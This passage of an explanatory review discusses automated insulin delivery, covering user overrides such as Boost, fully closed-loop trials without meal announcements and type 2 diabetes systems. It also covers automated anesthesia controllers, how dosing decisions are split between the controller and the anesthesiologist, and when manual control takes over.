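If the algorithm is delivering 2 units an hour, Boost raises this to 2.7. On days when people used Boost, they ran it for a median of 103 minutes, which at this rate would add 1.2 units. The algorithm can withdraw the increase at any point if glucose starts to fall, whereas a 3-unit bolus for a false meal goes in all at once and makes the meal record inaccurate.

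*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) analyzed eight weeks of data from each of 76 people aged 1 to 80. All had taken part in earlier trials, and each had at least ten days with Boost and ten without.

| | Boost days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.60% | 0.57% |
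| Time above 300 mg/dL | 2.37% | 0.98% |
| Time in range | 69.1% | 78.6% |

The confidence interval for the change in time below 70 mg/dL on Boost days runs from a decrease of 0.28 percentage points to an increase of 0.07, so Boost is unlikely to add more than about a minute a day on average. Ware and colleagues conclude that Boost is safe.

This is reassuring, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Boost days had 9.5 percentage points less time in range, almost certainly because people switched Boost on when their glucose was already high. This also biases the comparison of lows. Average glucose was 14.6 mg/dL higher on Boost days, so fewer lows might be expected, and an equal number could include some that Boost caused. Ware and colleagues also counted each day from midnight to midnight, so if someone used Boost at 10 p.m. and went low at 2 a.m., the low counted toward the next day.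 They acknowledge that their method could miss such delayed lows.

Boost gets much more use than the Omnipod's Activity feature. In a 2024 analysis of 7,464 users, *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, the median user turned on Boost 4.3 times a week, for 65 minutes at a time, and Ease-off 2.4 times a week, for 82 minutes. Boost was used most often for children aged 1 to 6, at 6.2 times a week, presumably by a parent. Young adults used it least often but left it on longest.

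### Error or missing information?

A user who changes a dose may be making a mistake, or may be responding to something the sensor can't detect, such as an infection that has halved the effect of insulin. With such an infection, the false meal entered at 240 mg/dL would have brought the 780G user down to 115 mg/dL instead of causing a dangerous low. The pump's records at the time of the entry could look the same with or without the infection.

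Ware and colleagues list situations in which automated systems have trouble lowering high glucose, including illness, the days before a period, high-fat meals and hormone surges during puberty, often because a built-in safety limit caps how much insulin the algorithm may deliver. Commenters on T1D Exchange give similar reasons for overriding. One changes doses every day because protein and fat also raise glucose and the calculator counts only carbohydrate. Another always needs more than the suggested dose to correct a high reading. Exercise can cause low glucose instead, and a user knows about a planned run before it affects glucose.

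Users can be right about why they need a different amount of insulin and still choose the wrong dose. Someone who adds 2 units before eating pizza may be right that it requires more insulin than its carbohydrate content alone would. But pizza digests slowly, so the extra insulin can cause low blood glucose before much of the glucose from the meal has reached the blood.

Comparing people who override often with people who rarely do won't show which explanation is more common, because frequent overriders may be unusually skilled or may have badly chosen settings that make every suggestion wrong. Comparing one person's days with each other is better, but high glucose prompts people to override, so those days will tend to look worse even if overriding helped.

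A more useful study would compare single decisions. Researchers could match moments when the same person had similar glucose, a similar trend and similar insulin on board, then compare the four hours after the person accepted the dose with the four hours after they changed it. Illness could still distort the result, because it affects both the decision and the outcome. Ware and colleagues had no data on why people used Boost. If pumps prompted users to select a reason, such as "ill", "fatty meal" or "exercise", whenever they changed a dose, researchers could check how often users are right.

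## Can insulin systems manage without being told about meals?

Automated insulin systems can keep many people with type 1 diabetes in the target glucose range for most of the day without meal announcements. In recent trials, users spent up to about two hours less per day in range without announcements than with them. MiniMed, Insulet and Tandem are developing pumps meant to work without announcements, but none had reached the market by early December 2026.

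Companies call insulin systems that work without being told about meals "fully closed loop". *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as contested. Some people reserve it for systems that need no input from the user. Even if a system can handle meals on its own, the user may still have to tell it before going for a run, and someone has to replace the infusion set on every pump.

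### Why meals are difficult

Suppose someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate at noon and needs 6 units of insulin to cover it. If insulin in the blood peaks 65 minutes after a dose, the figure used in the iLet's model, a bolus at 11:45 will peak at 12:50. If the meal isn't announced, the controller has to wait until glucose has risen enough to rule out sensor noise. If that takes 30 minutes, even all 6 units delivered in a single dose won't peak until 1:35.

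By then glucose may already have peaked. In *The CRUMB study*, Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026) had 20 adolescents eat 30-gram breakfasts at home, sometimes with a bolus and sometimes without. Half used the MiniMed 780G and half Control-IQ. Glucose peaked at an average of 226 mg/dL after 86 minutes when breakfast was unannounced, compared with a peak of 182 mg/dL when it was announced.

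A controller could give a larger dose to catch up, but the extra insulin would still be acting at 3 or 4 p.m., when little of the food was left to absorb, and could cause low blood sugar.

Controllers therefore tend to respond cautiously, which mainly results in high glucose. In the four hours after breakfast, the adolescents spent 66.8% of the time in range without a bolus and 82.9% with one, a difference of 39 minutes. They spent less time below 70 mg/dL without a bolus (0.4% against 2.5%).

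Larger meals are harder to manage without a meal announcement. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025), adults using CamAPS FX ate 60 grams of carbohydrate without a bolus. With standard insulin, their glucose was in range for only 19% of the next four hours, or about 45 minutes.

### Detecting the meal

Some algorithms respond to the rise in glucose without identifying a meal. Others try to detect the meal, estimate its size and dose for it. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of both kinds. One of the simpler detectors compares the glucose level, its rate of rise and its acceleration with thresholds set for each patient, and registers a meal when enough of these measures exceed their thresholds within five minutes.

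The median detector in the review detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone eating three meals a day, a detector with both of these rates would miss about 11 meals a month and report about 6 that never happened. A false detection can do the same harm as a false carbohydrate entry.

Algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. In one simulation, the algorithm recognized meals successfully but with a 40-minute delay, and time in range was lower than when meals were announced. Researchers have tried to avoid the delay by detecting eating from wrist movements or predicting mealtimes from a person's pump records. Much of the evidence on meal detection still comes from simulated patients.

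The open-source OpenAPS algorithm limits the damage from a wrong guess by cutting basal insulin when it gives a small bolus, so the person gets insulin earlier but not immediately more of it. For example, a pump with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour could give half a unit at once and then no basal insulin for 30 minutes. If glucose keeps rising, the algorithm can give another small bolus. If the rise was only sensor noise, by the end of the half hour the person has received no more insulin than the basal rate would have supplied.

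### Faster insulin and other drugs

Faster insulin would shorten the delay after detection. Thabit and colleagues tested this by giving 17 adults the same unannounced meal twice, once with standard lispro and once with an ultra-rapid version. Over the eight-hour session, time in range was 39.9% with standard lispro and 49.3% with the ultra-rapid version, a difference of 45 minutes, with a confidence interval from 4 minutes worse to 95 minutes better. They call the trend clinically meaningful, but the trial was too small to show that the benefit is real.

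In an eight-week trial, ultra-rapid lispro increased time in the target glucose range by 2.5 percentage points, or 36 minutes a day, in people using a hybrid system. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from announcing meals.

Another approach is to add a second hormone, glucagon, which raises blood glucose. A pump that carried both hormones could dose insulin more aggressively and use glucagon to counter low blood glucose, but it would need a second drug supply.

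Drugs that users take separately could make automated dosing easier. GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide, reduce the rise in glucose after meals but can cause nausea and other stomach problems. SGLT2 inhibitors make the kidneys remove glucose, but they increase the risk of ketoacidosis in type 1 diabetes. Bellini suggests that sensors measuring both glucose and ketones could renew interest in SGLT2 inhibitors. Abbott received European approval for such a sensor in late May 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

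### The Vivera trial

MiniMed designed its Vivera algorithm with a simulator containing about 20,000 virtual patients. Tirosh and colleagues published the first trial in people in October 2026. In it, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used the system for three consecutive three-week phases. Bellini gives the time in range for each phase; the other columns convert it to hours and minutes.

| Phase, in order | Time in range | Time in range per day | Difference from the first phase |
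|---|---|---|---|
| Announce every meal | 82.3% | 19 h 45 min | |
| Announce no meals | 73.8% | 17 h 43 min | −122 minutes |
| Announce at will | 76.7% | 18 h 24 min | −81 minutes |

Without meal announcements, participants lost about two hours a day (8.5 percentage points) of time in the target glucose range. When they could choose when to announce meals, they recovered about a third of that time. In all three phases, participants were below 54 mg/dL for only 3 to 4 minutes a day (0.2% to 0.3% of the time), and the device caused no serious adverse events.

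All participants went through the phases in the same order, so the differences may partly reflect the passage of time. By the last phase, they had used Vivera for six weeks and had seen how it handled unannounced meals, which may have helped them decide which meals to announce. A holiday or illness could also have affected one phase more than another.

These participants also had unusually good control at the start, with an average HbA1c of 6.9% and about 83% of the time in range on the 780G during the run-in. Bellini notes that Vivera with full announcements only matched the older algorithm, so its advance must be in handling unannounced meals. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test the same people on the 780G without announcements, so it doesn't show how much better Vivera is at this than the pump they already had.

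Vivera users can begin automated mode immediately after entering a total daily insulin dose, whereas the 780G first requires a period in manual mode. Vivera users can also choose a glucose target as low as 90 mg/dL, but most participants stayed at 100.

### Announcing meals without counting

Users can announce a meal without counting carbohydrates exactly, either by pressing a button for a small or large meal or by entering the same amount every time. If someone with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit always enters 50 grams, the pump gives 5 units. That is 2 units too many for a 30-gram meal, so the algorithm has to hold back basal insulin, and 3 units too few for an 80-gram meal, so the algorithm has to add the rest. In both cases the pump delivers some insulin at the start of the meal, when it is most useful.

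Lal and colleagues describe a trial of this method in 32 adults using AndroidAPS, an open-source phone app that runs the OpenAPS algorithm. Over two weeks, time in range averaged 79.2% with fixed 50-gram entries and 73.4% with conventional treatment without automation, a gain of 84 minutes a day. Because the treatments also differed in automation, the trial doesn't show that a fixed entry works as well as counting. Thabit and colleagues cite a trial that compared the two methods in young people using CamAPS FX and found that simplified announcements were not meaningfully worse.

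In the Pancreas4ALL study, 16 adolescents at a residential camp each spent three days counting carbohydrates, three days describing meals without numbers and three days not announcing meals at all, in random order. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes. This is encouraging, but three days per mode at a supervised camp is weak evidence of how teenagers would manage at home.

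### Open-source systems without announcements

The best evidence on stopping meal announcements altogether comes from CLOSE-IT, a randomized trial of AndroidAPS in adults with type 1 diabetes. After all participants had announced meals for 12 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned half to stop and half to continue for another 12 weeks.

At the end of the trial, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, people spent 32 fewer minutes a day in range without announcements (2.2 percentage points), with a confidence interval from 89 fewer minutes to 24 more. The result met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning that any loss was within a limit the researchers had set in advance.

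Lal and colleagues, some of whom contributed to OpenAPS, present these results as preliminary. They caution that CLOSE-IT excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, so its findings may not apply to everyone. But the exclusion also made the trial a harder test, because algorithms handle small amounts of carbohydrate more easily.

The loss in CLOSE-IT was about a quarter of the loss in the Vivera trial, but this doesn't mean AndroidAPS is the better algorithm. The CLOSE-IT participants spent only 69% of the time in range even when they announced meals, so their announcements may have been less accurate and stopping them may have done less harm. The Vivera participants did better without announcements than the CLOSE-IT participants did with them, probably in part because their glucose was better controlled to begin with.

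OpenAPS users can decide meal by meal how much to enter. It doesn't learn from meal announcements, so irregular entries don't distort later doses as they can on the iLet. But OpenAPS is harder to set up, because it has more adjustable settings than any other automated system and few clinicians know them well.

Stopping meal announcements also makes the user more dependent on the sensor. If the sensor fails during dinner, someone who boluses for the meal still gets insulin for it, but someone who relies on the algorithm may get only background insulin until readings return.

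### Type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes are easier to treat without meal announcements because most still make some insulin of their own. Low glucose is also less of a concern for them, which gives designers more freedom.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) reviews two crossover trials of CamAPS HX, a fully closed-loop app from the Cambridge group that developed CamAPS FX. In the first, the app raised time in range from 37.7% to 52.8% in 26 adults on dialysis. Insulin is hard to dose in these patients because failing kidneys clear it more slowly. One participant had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time. Most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes.

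The second trial enrolled 28 adults who were not selected for kidney disease and tested each treatment for eight weeks. Time in range was 66.3% with the app and 32.3% with usual treatment. The estimated difference was 35.3 points, or almost eight and a half hours a day. HbA1c was 7.3% after the closed-loop period and 8.7% after usual treatment, and time below 70 mg/dL did not increase.

Part of this gain may come from the comparison, because participants couldn't see their sensor readings during usual treatment. The trials therefore don't show how much better the app is than injections guided by visible readings. Letting an algorithm handle meals can save work, but in the second trial people worried more about low glucose while using the app, although their lows hadn't increased. Their general diabetes distress didn't change.

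Insulet is developing a system that takes decisions away from clinicians as well as patients. Everyone starts on the same dose, and the algorithm adapts from there, according to MedTech Dive. It has to adapt widely, since some participants in Insulet's feasibility research needed 10 units a day and others 150. The company wants primary care practices to be able to use the system without choosing settings. It says about 70% of people with type 2 diabetes get their care at these practices.

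In EVOLUTION 2, a trial of 24 people, the final version of the algorithm achieved 68% time in range without boluses. Insulet reported in June 2026 that 36 adults in the next study, EVOLUTION 3, reached 64%, which the company describes as a 12% improvement. Their insulin use fell from 86 to 58 units a day, and 86% said they were satisfied or highly satisfied. The EVOLUTION 3 results come from a company announcement about a small study, and they don't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of extra attention.

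Insulet also tested whether users of its planned Omnipod 6, a hybrid system, could give fewer boluses. Participants in the STRIVE trial used the new algorithm for four weeks with their usual boluses, then aimed for three or fewer a day. Among people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over, time in range was 77% in the first phase and 76% in the second, when they gave 2.2 fewer boluses a day. That would be a good trade, but these participants, too, had good control at the start. The announcement does not include these figures for the 65 participants under 14, whose meals are often the hardest to predict.

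### The pivotal trials

Larger trials should settle some of these questions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *GATEWAY* describes a study of MiniMed's NMX8 system that appears to be Vivera's pivotal trial. The plan is to enroll about 400 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes and randomly assign them to bolus for every meal, for no meals or as they wish. Using separate groups, each on the pump for about 90 days, avoids the fixed order of the feasibility trial.

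GATEWAY may still miss some of the people who most need help with meals, because it excludes anyone who has had ketoacidosis in the previous six months, and ketoacidosis is more likely in people who often skip insulin. Participants also keep a log of meals and exercise, which may change how they eat.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that MiniMed had finished enrolling its pivotal trial and planned to launch the algorithm later in 2027. MiniMed also plans to compare NMX8 with other commercial systems in a trial of 230 adults with type 1 diabetes, which would help fill the gap left by the feasibility trial.

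Insulet's pivotal trial, EVOLVE, covers only type 2 diabetes and will enroll up to 350 adults. Mount Sinai's *Evaluation of the Fully Closed Loop Omnipod® System in Type 2 Diabetes* lists a start date of April 30, 2026. The main comparison with standard treatment comes after 15 weeks, and the randomized period continues to week 26. Insulet expects to apply to FDA in 2027 and launch in 2028. Tandem also aims to file in 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

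### A standard for fully closed loops

In October 2026, Marks and colleagues published a roadmap that defines what a fully closed loop for type 1 diabetes should achieve. Marks works for Breakthrough T1D, a research charity formerly called JDRF. Under the roadmap, a system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity. The roadmap doesn't prescribe a technology, so a system may use one hormone or two, or rely on an additional drug.

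The classes depend on time in tight range, the share of time between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Marks and colleagues chose this measure because emerging evidence links it more closely than ordinary time in range to damage to small blood vessels. Bellini gives the thresholds:

| Class | Time between 70 and 140 mg/dL | Minimum hours a day | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | 12 | No |
| 2 | Over 70% | 16.8 | No |
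| 1 | Over 90% | 21.6 | No |
| 1a | Over 90% | 21.6 | Yes |

Every class also requires less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL. To reach Class 1a, a system must keep users from going below that level at any point during 30 minutes of moderate exercise. Users start the test in tight range and must not have eaten carbohydrate for two hours, which limits how much insulin is still acting. An unplanned run an hour after lunch would be harder, because the algorithm might have just delivered several units for the meal.

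Spending 50% of the time in tight range is roughly equivalent to spending 70% in the ordinary range. By that conversion, Vivera's 73.8% without meal announcements would put it a little above the minimum for Class 3. It is still far below Class 1, which requires close to normal glucose.

In addition to glucose results, qualifying requires trials that enroll representative participants and measure their distress and quality of life. People who score poorly at the start must improve meaningfully, and those doing well must not get worse. Bellini explains that these requirements should prevent companies from testing only highly engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets. Vivera hasn't yet met them because its first trial didn't establish how much each way of announcing meals reduces burden.

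A system can still qualify if it lets people announce meals or give boluses, as long as neither is mandatory. MiniMed says Vivera users will be able to bolus. Trials therefore need to report results with and without boluses separately, as GATEWAY's three groups should allow. Otherwise, users who bolus conscientiously could make an algorithm look better than it is.

### Is the loss worth it?

Two hours a day is a substantial loss for someone who announces every meal reliably. Thabit and colleagues cite an international consensus that a change of 5 percentage points in time in range is clinically relevant, and the Vivera participants lost 8.5. If the loss lasted for years, it could increase the risk of eye and kidney damage.

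Someone who often forgets to bolus has less to lose by giving up meal announcements, because they aren't getting the full benefit of them now. Thabit and colleagues cite a trial in adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes that tested a fully closed loop, using ultra-rapid insulin, against an ordinary pump and sensor. Time in range was 50% with the closed loop and 36% without it. Although 50% would disappoint a Vivera participant, these adults gained about three hours in range a day.

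Users can also announce only some meals. If the Vivera participants ate three meals a day, each announcement added about 41 minutes in range on average. The gain is probably larger for a big plate of pasta than for toast, so a user could announce the pasta and leave the toast to the algorithm. Some people will think 41 minutes is worth the effort of counting carbohydrates, while others will prefer to eat with friends without thinking about their pump.

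The patient should normally choose whether to announce meals, because the patient does the daily work and lives with any complications. A clinician can help by suggesting the patient try a few weeks each way and compare glucose, lows and how tiring each period was. The choice may change with circumstances. A woman planning a pregnancy has a strong reason to announce meals for a while even if she dislikes it, and a parent may decide differently for a toddler than a teenager would for themselves.

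Manufacturers can take this choice away by removing the option to bolus. For an adult with type 2 diabetes who has never counted carbohydrates, that may be a reasonable tradeoff for a system simple enough to start in primary care. In type 1 diabetes, the Vivera results are a good reason to keep the option, since even people using an algorithm designed for unannounced meals did better when they could bolus.

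## What does an anesthesia controller decide, and what stays with the anesthesiologist?

An anesthesia controller sets the infusion rate of the sedative and, in some systems, of the opioid and muscle relaxant. The anesthesiologist remains responsible for almost everything else, including the patient's breathing, most treatment of blood pressure, and finding the cause when something goes wrong. An insulin user can announce a meal or refuse a dose, but a surgical patient is unconscious, so only the anesthesiologist can overrule the controller.

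### One operation with ACTIVA

Schiavo and colleagues tested ACTIVA, a PID controller, in 139 plastic surgery patients in Brescia, Italy. The controller runs on a personal computer, receives BIS from a monitor, and sends infusion rates for propofol and remifentanil to two syringe pumps.

The anesthesiologist attaches the BIS sensor, sets the target (50 in the trial), chooses the balance between the two drugs and starts the system. At the trial's median doses, the pumps deliver 133 mg of propofol and 151 micrograms of remifentanil to a 70 kg patient in under two minutes, and BIS drops below 60.

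These drugs also suppress breathing, so the anesthesiologist has to ventilate the patient through a mask and then put a tube into the windpipe. This takes both hands, as Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*. ACTIVA controls only two drugs, so the anesthesiologist also handles any muscle relaxant.

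During surgery, ACTIVA adjusts both infusions to keep BIS near 50. It has no input for heart rate, blood pressure or blood loss. If blood pressure falls, the anesthesiologist has to find out whether the cause is too much anesthetic, bleeding or an allergic reaction, because each needs a different treatment. The anesthesiologist can also talk to the surgeon and prepare for a painful step, which a PID controller can't do.

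Once the surgeon has closed the skin, automatic control ends and both infusions stop. The anesthesiologist then decides when to remove the breathing tube. In a trial of the Chinese system CONCERT-CL (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*), anesthesiologists removed the tube an average of nine minutes after the infusions stopped, when patients were conscious, responsive and breathing on their own with good oxygen levels.

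### One signal for two drugs

Propofol and remifentanil strengthen each other's effects, so many combinations can produce a BIS of 50, from a lot of propofol with little remifentanil to the reverse. BIS alone can't determine both doses, so the designer has to add a rule for how much of each drug to give.

ACTIVA gives remifentanil in proportion to propofol. The anesthesiologist sets the ratio, from 0.5 to 15 micrograms of remifentanil per milligram of propofol, and can change it during surgery. At a ratio of 2, a patient receiving 434 mg of propofol an hour would also get 868 micrograms of remifentanil an hour.

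A rise in BIS may mean that the patient needs more sedation, or that surgery is causing pain. In the earlier worked example, an incision pushed BIS from 50 to 62, and the PID formula raised propofol by 40%, to 608 mg an hour. With the ratio at 2, remifentanil would also rise by 40%, to 1,216 micrograms an hour, whatever caused BIS to rise.

An anesthesiologist who thinks the incision raised BIS could instead increase the ratio of remifentanil to propofol to 3. At the original propofol rate, the patient would receive 1,302 micrograms of remifentanil an hour and no extra propofol. As the opioid lowered BIS, the controller would reduce both infusions.

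The opposite problem is harder to spot. If heart rate and blood pressure climb while BIS stays at 50, the patient may need more pain relief, but ACTIVA will change nothing. The anesthesiologist has to notice the climb and adjust the ratio.

Schiavo and colleagues kept the ratio of remifentanil to propofol at 2 throughout every operation, so their trial doesn't show whether adjusting it helps. The pumps also don't seem to have always delivered the drugs at that ratio. At the median propofol rate of 6.2 mg/kg/h, a ratio of 2 would give 0.21 micrograms of remifentanil per kilogram per minute, but the reported median was 0.16.

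Other systems divide control of the two drugs differently. According to Schiavo and colleagues, the iControl-RP system lets the user choose a baseline remifentanil rate, while Dual-Loop sets it by built-in rules. McSleepy, which Thomas Hemmerling's group developed at McGill University in Montreal, doses remifentanil from a second signal, a pain score based on heart rate and blood pressure. The score helps distinguish pain from light sedation, but bleeding and heart drugs also change heart rate and blood pressure.

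### How the other systems divide the work

| System | Who or what doses remifentanil | Who or what doses the muscle relaxant |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVA | Controller, at the anesthesiologist's ratio | Anesthesiologist |
| CONCERT-CL | Anesthesiologist | Controller |
| SIGO pump | Anesthesiologist | Anesthesiologist |
| McSleepy | Controller | Controller |
| AsisTIVA | Controller | Controller |

All five systems dose propofol automatically from BIS. CONCERT-CL does this through target-controlled infusion. The anesthesiologist picks the first target concentration, and the controller then adjusts it based on the average BIS over the past three minutes. Averaging stops a burst of interference from changing the dose, but it slows the response. If BIS jumps from 50 to 65, the three-minute average a minute later is only 55, still within the range the system accepts.

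A pump from another Chinese company, Beijing SIGO, responds faster. It averages BIS over five seconds and can change the infusion every 15 seconds, according to Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), who tested it in *Accuracy of closed-loop and open-loop propofol delivery systems by bispectral index monitoring*. Its highest rate is 1,200 mL an hour, enough to deliver 50 mg of propofol in 15 seconds. That rate is about 26 times the average maintenance rate in the trial, so the limit would do little to prevent an overdose during surgery.

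AsisTIVA, made by the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, and McSleepy take over more drug decisions than the other systems compared here. AsisTIVA aims for a BIS of 45. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) explain its calculations in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*. The software pairs BIS readings with the predicted propofol concentration in the patient's brain and fits an S-shaped curve to the pairs. The propofol target for that patient is the concentration at which the curve crosses 45, and the software keeps updating this target during surgery.

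To choose a remifentanil dose without a pain monitor, AsisTIVA estimates how much propofol the opioid can replace. It fits a second curve:

y = c/(x − a) + b

Here x is the remifentanil concentration, y is the propofol concentration needed for a BIS of 45, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the patient. As remifentanil increases, the propofol concentration needed falls more and more slowly, and never below b. At the bend of the curve, where its slope is −1, the patient needs √c more propofol than this minimum. AsisTIVA targets the remifentanil concentration at which this excess has fallen to 20% of √c.

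Suppose a is 0, b is 2 and c is 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Remifentanil (ng/mL) | Propofol needed (µg/mL) |
|---|---|
| 1 (the bend) | 3.0 |
| 5 (AsisTIVA's target) | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 |

Doubling remifentanil from 5 to 10 would save only 0.1 µg/mL of propofol, so the software stops at 5.

This is a clever way to work around the lack of a pain monitor, but the curve measures remifentanil's effect on BIS, and pain relief may level off at a different dose. Nagata and colleagues say AsisTIVA gives more opioid than an anesthesiologist would, which partly compensates for this possible difference. It can also add a quick extra dose when its estimate of the patient's need rises suddenly.

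For the muscle relaxant, rocuronium, a monitor sends four electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the twitches that follow. The first dose stops all four twitches. Once one returns, AsisTIVA keeps rocuronium at the concentration predicted for the moment it came back.

Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the anesthesiologist can't set AsisTIVA to favor pain relief over sedation, or the reverse. ACTIVA was designed to leave this choice with the anesthesiologist. For example, a doctor who wants to keep propofol low in a frail patient could do so on ACTIVA by raising the ratio of painkiller to propofol. On AsisTIVA, the doctor would have to dose at least one of the drugs by hand.

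### Giving a dose by hand

AsisTIVA lets the anesthesiologist take over some drugs and leave others automatic. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) lists the possible combinations. Rocuronium can be manual while propofol and remifentanil are automatic, or the reverse. Remifentanil can be manual while propofol is automatic, but it can't be automatic while propofol is manual, because the remifentanil calculation depends on the automatic propofol target.

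In the CONCERT-CL trial, anesthesiologists could give drugs by hand or switch from automatic to manual infusion whenever they needed to. On the SIGO pump, the operator chooses the propofol concentration in manual mode, and the controller chooses it in automatic mode. On ACTIVA, the user can change the ratio to give more or less opioid without leaving automatic control.

Extra drugs can cause a controller to set the wrong dose, even when the anesthesiologist has good reason to give them. Nihon Kohden told regulators that AsisTIVA would reduce propofol if another painkiller lowered BIS. The regulators accepted that the immediate risk was low but had the company warn users that nobody had tested the system with drugs other than the three in its trial.

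### AsisTIVA in Japan

Japan approved AsisTIVA on September 29, 2022, according to *New Medical Devices Approved in FY2022*, a list from PMDA, the country's medical device review agency. It appears in the list as "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia". Nihon Kohden had wanted to call it "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but reviewers worried that "robotic" would suggest that the software replaced anesthesiologists.

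The approval covers adults, except pregnant women and patients with a severe illness that constantly threatens their life. It also excludes heart and blood vessel surgery and operations that cool the body. Anesthesiologists must be trained in the system and follow their professional society's guidelines. Nihon Kohden must also monitor safety in routine use for four years and eight months, under a plan covering 150 patients at two hospitals.

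The product went on sale in July 2023, according to *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), a report from AMED, the government agency that funded the product's development. Uptake has been slow. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, February 2025) reported that three university hospitals were certified to use it, Tohoku, Tokushima and Fukui, the last of which helped develop it.

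In April 2024, Tokushima became the second hospital in Japan to adopt AsisTIVA. It had used the system in more than 200 operations by August 2025, according to Tokushima University's press release *全静脈麻酔支援システム(AsisTIVA)の導入* (2025). That is around 12 a month, compared with about 2.85 million operations under general anesthesia a year across Japan.

### When should automatic control end?

BIS can be wrong while the monitor still shows a number. Electric surgical knives and muscle activity both interfere with the signal. Xie and colleagues warn that a patient's movement can raise BIS and trigger unwanted propofol, so anesthesiologists in their trial gave repeated doses of a muscle relaxant. The relaxant protects the signal but also removes movement as a warning that the patient is waking up.

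When the signal is unusable, a controller can hold the dose, raise it or stop the drug. Stopping would be dangerous in a paralyzed patient, because propofol wears off within minutes. CONCERT-CL can hold the target concentration through a disturbance. This works well if nothing changes, but an incision could leave the patient too lightly anesthetized.

AsisTIVA gradually raises the propofol target when BIS is invalid, the signal quality is poor or muscle activity is too high. This makes waking during surgery less likely, but more propofol can lower blood pressure, so a person should take over if there is a long gap in the signal. AsisTIVA also keeps the target at or above 1.4 µg/mL, or 1.0 for patients aged 80 and over. In one trial patient, BIS was often below 35 even though propofol was at the minimum. The anesthesiologist would have to decide whether such a patient should get less.

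Schiavo and colleagues' short trial report doesn't describe how ACTIVA handles a lost signal, but any PID controller needs a rule for this. If the reading froze at 62 and the controller treated it as current, the integral term, with the gains from the earlier example, would raise the propofol rate by 24 mg an hour every minute. After ten minutes, the patient would be getting an extra 240 mg an hour because of an outdated reading.

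Equipment can also fail while the BIS signal is good. AsisTIVA displays a warning if it loses contact with a monitor or pump, or if the software malfunctions. A faulty pump or monitor sounds its own alarm. If following the on-screen instructions doesn't restore automatic control, the anesthesiologist stops it and controls the pumps manually. The pumps and monitors still display the information needed to continue.

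Alarms don't catch every failure. Matsuki and colleagues report three operations in which AsisTIVA didn't deliver rocuronium as intended. In one, the pump detected a blockage. In another, the syringe was moving, but propofol had flowed back into the line and kept the rocuronium from reaching the patient. In the third, someone had attached the twitch monitor's electrode incorrectly, and the patient moved during surgery. None of the patients was harmed, but the drug can fail to work even when the pump is functioning and the monitor's reading is plausible.

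Sudden bleeding is a reason to take over even when the BIS signal is perfect. The anesthesiologist may want to cut propofol quickly to protect blood pressure and accept lighter anesthesia for a few minutes, while a controller keeps adjusting the dose to reach its target. Japanese regulators excluded heart and blood vessel surgery partly because these patients' circulation is often unstable. For other patients, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare report says the anesthesiologist must be able to recognize that automatic control isn't working, know what dose the patient has been getting, and switch to manual. To help the anesthesiologist track the dose, AsisTIVA displays the dosing history and predicted drug concentrations.

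### Adding loops for blood pressure and fluids

Researchers have added automatic blood pressure treatment to the anesthetic system. In *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system*, Nagata, Morinushi and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that gives phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, when mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. An arm cuff measures the pressure every two and a half minutes. The loop isn't meant to diagnose the cause of low pressure, and the anesthesiologist can add a dose by hand without switching off the loop.

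Matsuki and colleagues also automated fluid delivery. Their system gives phenylephrine whenever blood pressure is below 65, but speeds up fluids only if the heart is also pumping less blood per beat than expected. This avoids giving too much fluid to a patient whose pressure is low only because their blood vessels have relaxed. The system returns control to the anesthesiologist for the rest of the operation after five low pressure readings in a row, or when fluids reach a preset limit, such as 30 minutes at 1,200 mL an hour. Five of 39 patients were switched to manual control, all because phenylephrine hadn't raised their pressure enough.

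Loops that work separately can act against each other. Suppose interference makes BIS read 12 points too high, so a patient at 50 appears to be at 62. The anesthetic loop adds propofol until the monitor shows 50, when the true value is 38. The extra propofol relaxes the blood vessels and mean pressure drops to 60, so the blood pressure loop gives phenylephrine, which raises it again. Both numbers on the screen are now on target, but the patient is getting too much propofol and a second drug to offset it. Without the blood pressure loop, the low pressure might have led the anesthesiologist to question the propofol dose.

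Bleeding can create a similar problem if phenylephrine and fluids keep pressure normal for a while and delay the diagnosis. Handing over after five failed doses limits the delay, but five readings take at least ten minutes. A safer design would alert the anesthesiologist whenever propofol and phenylephrine were both rising.

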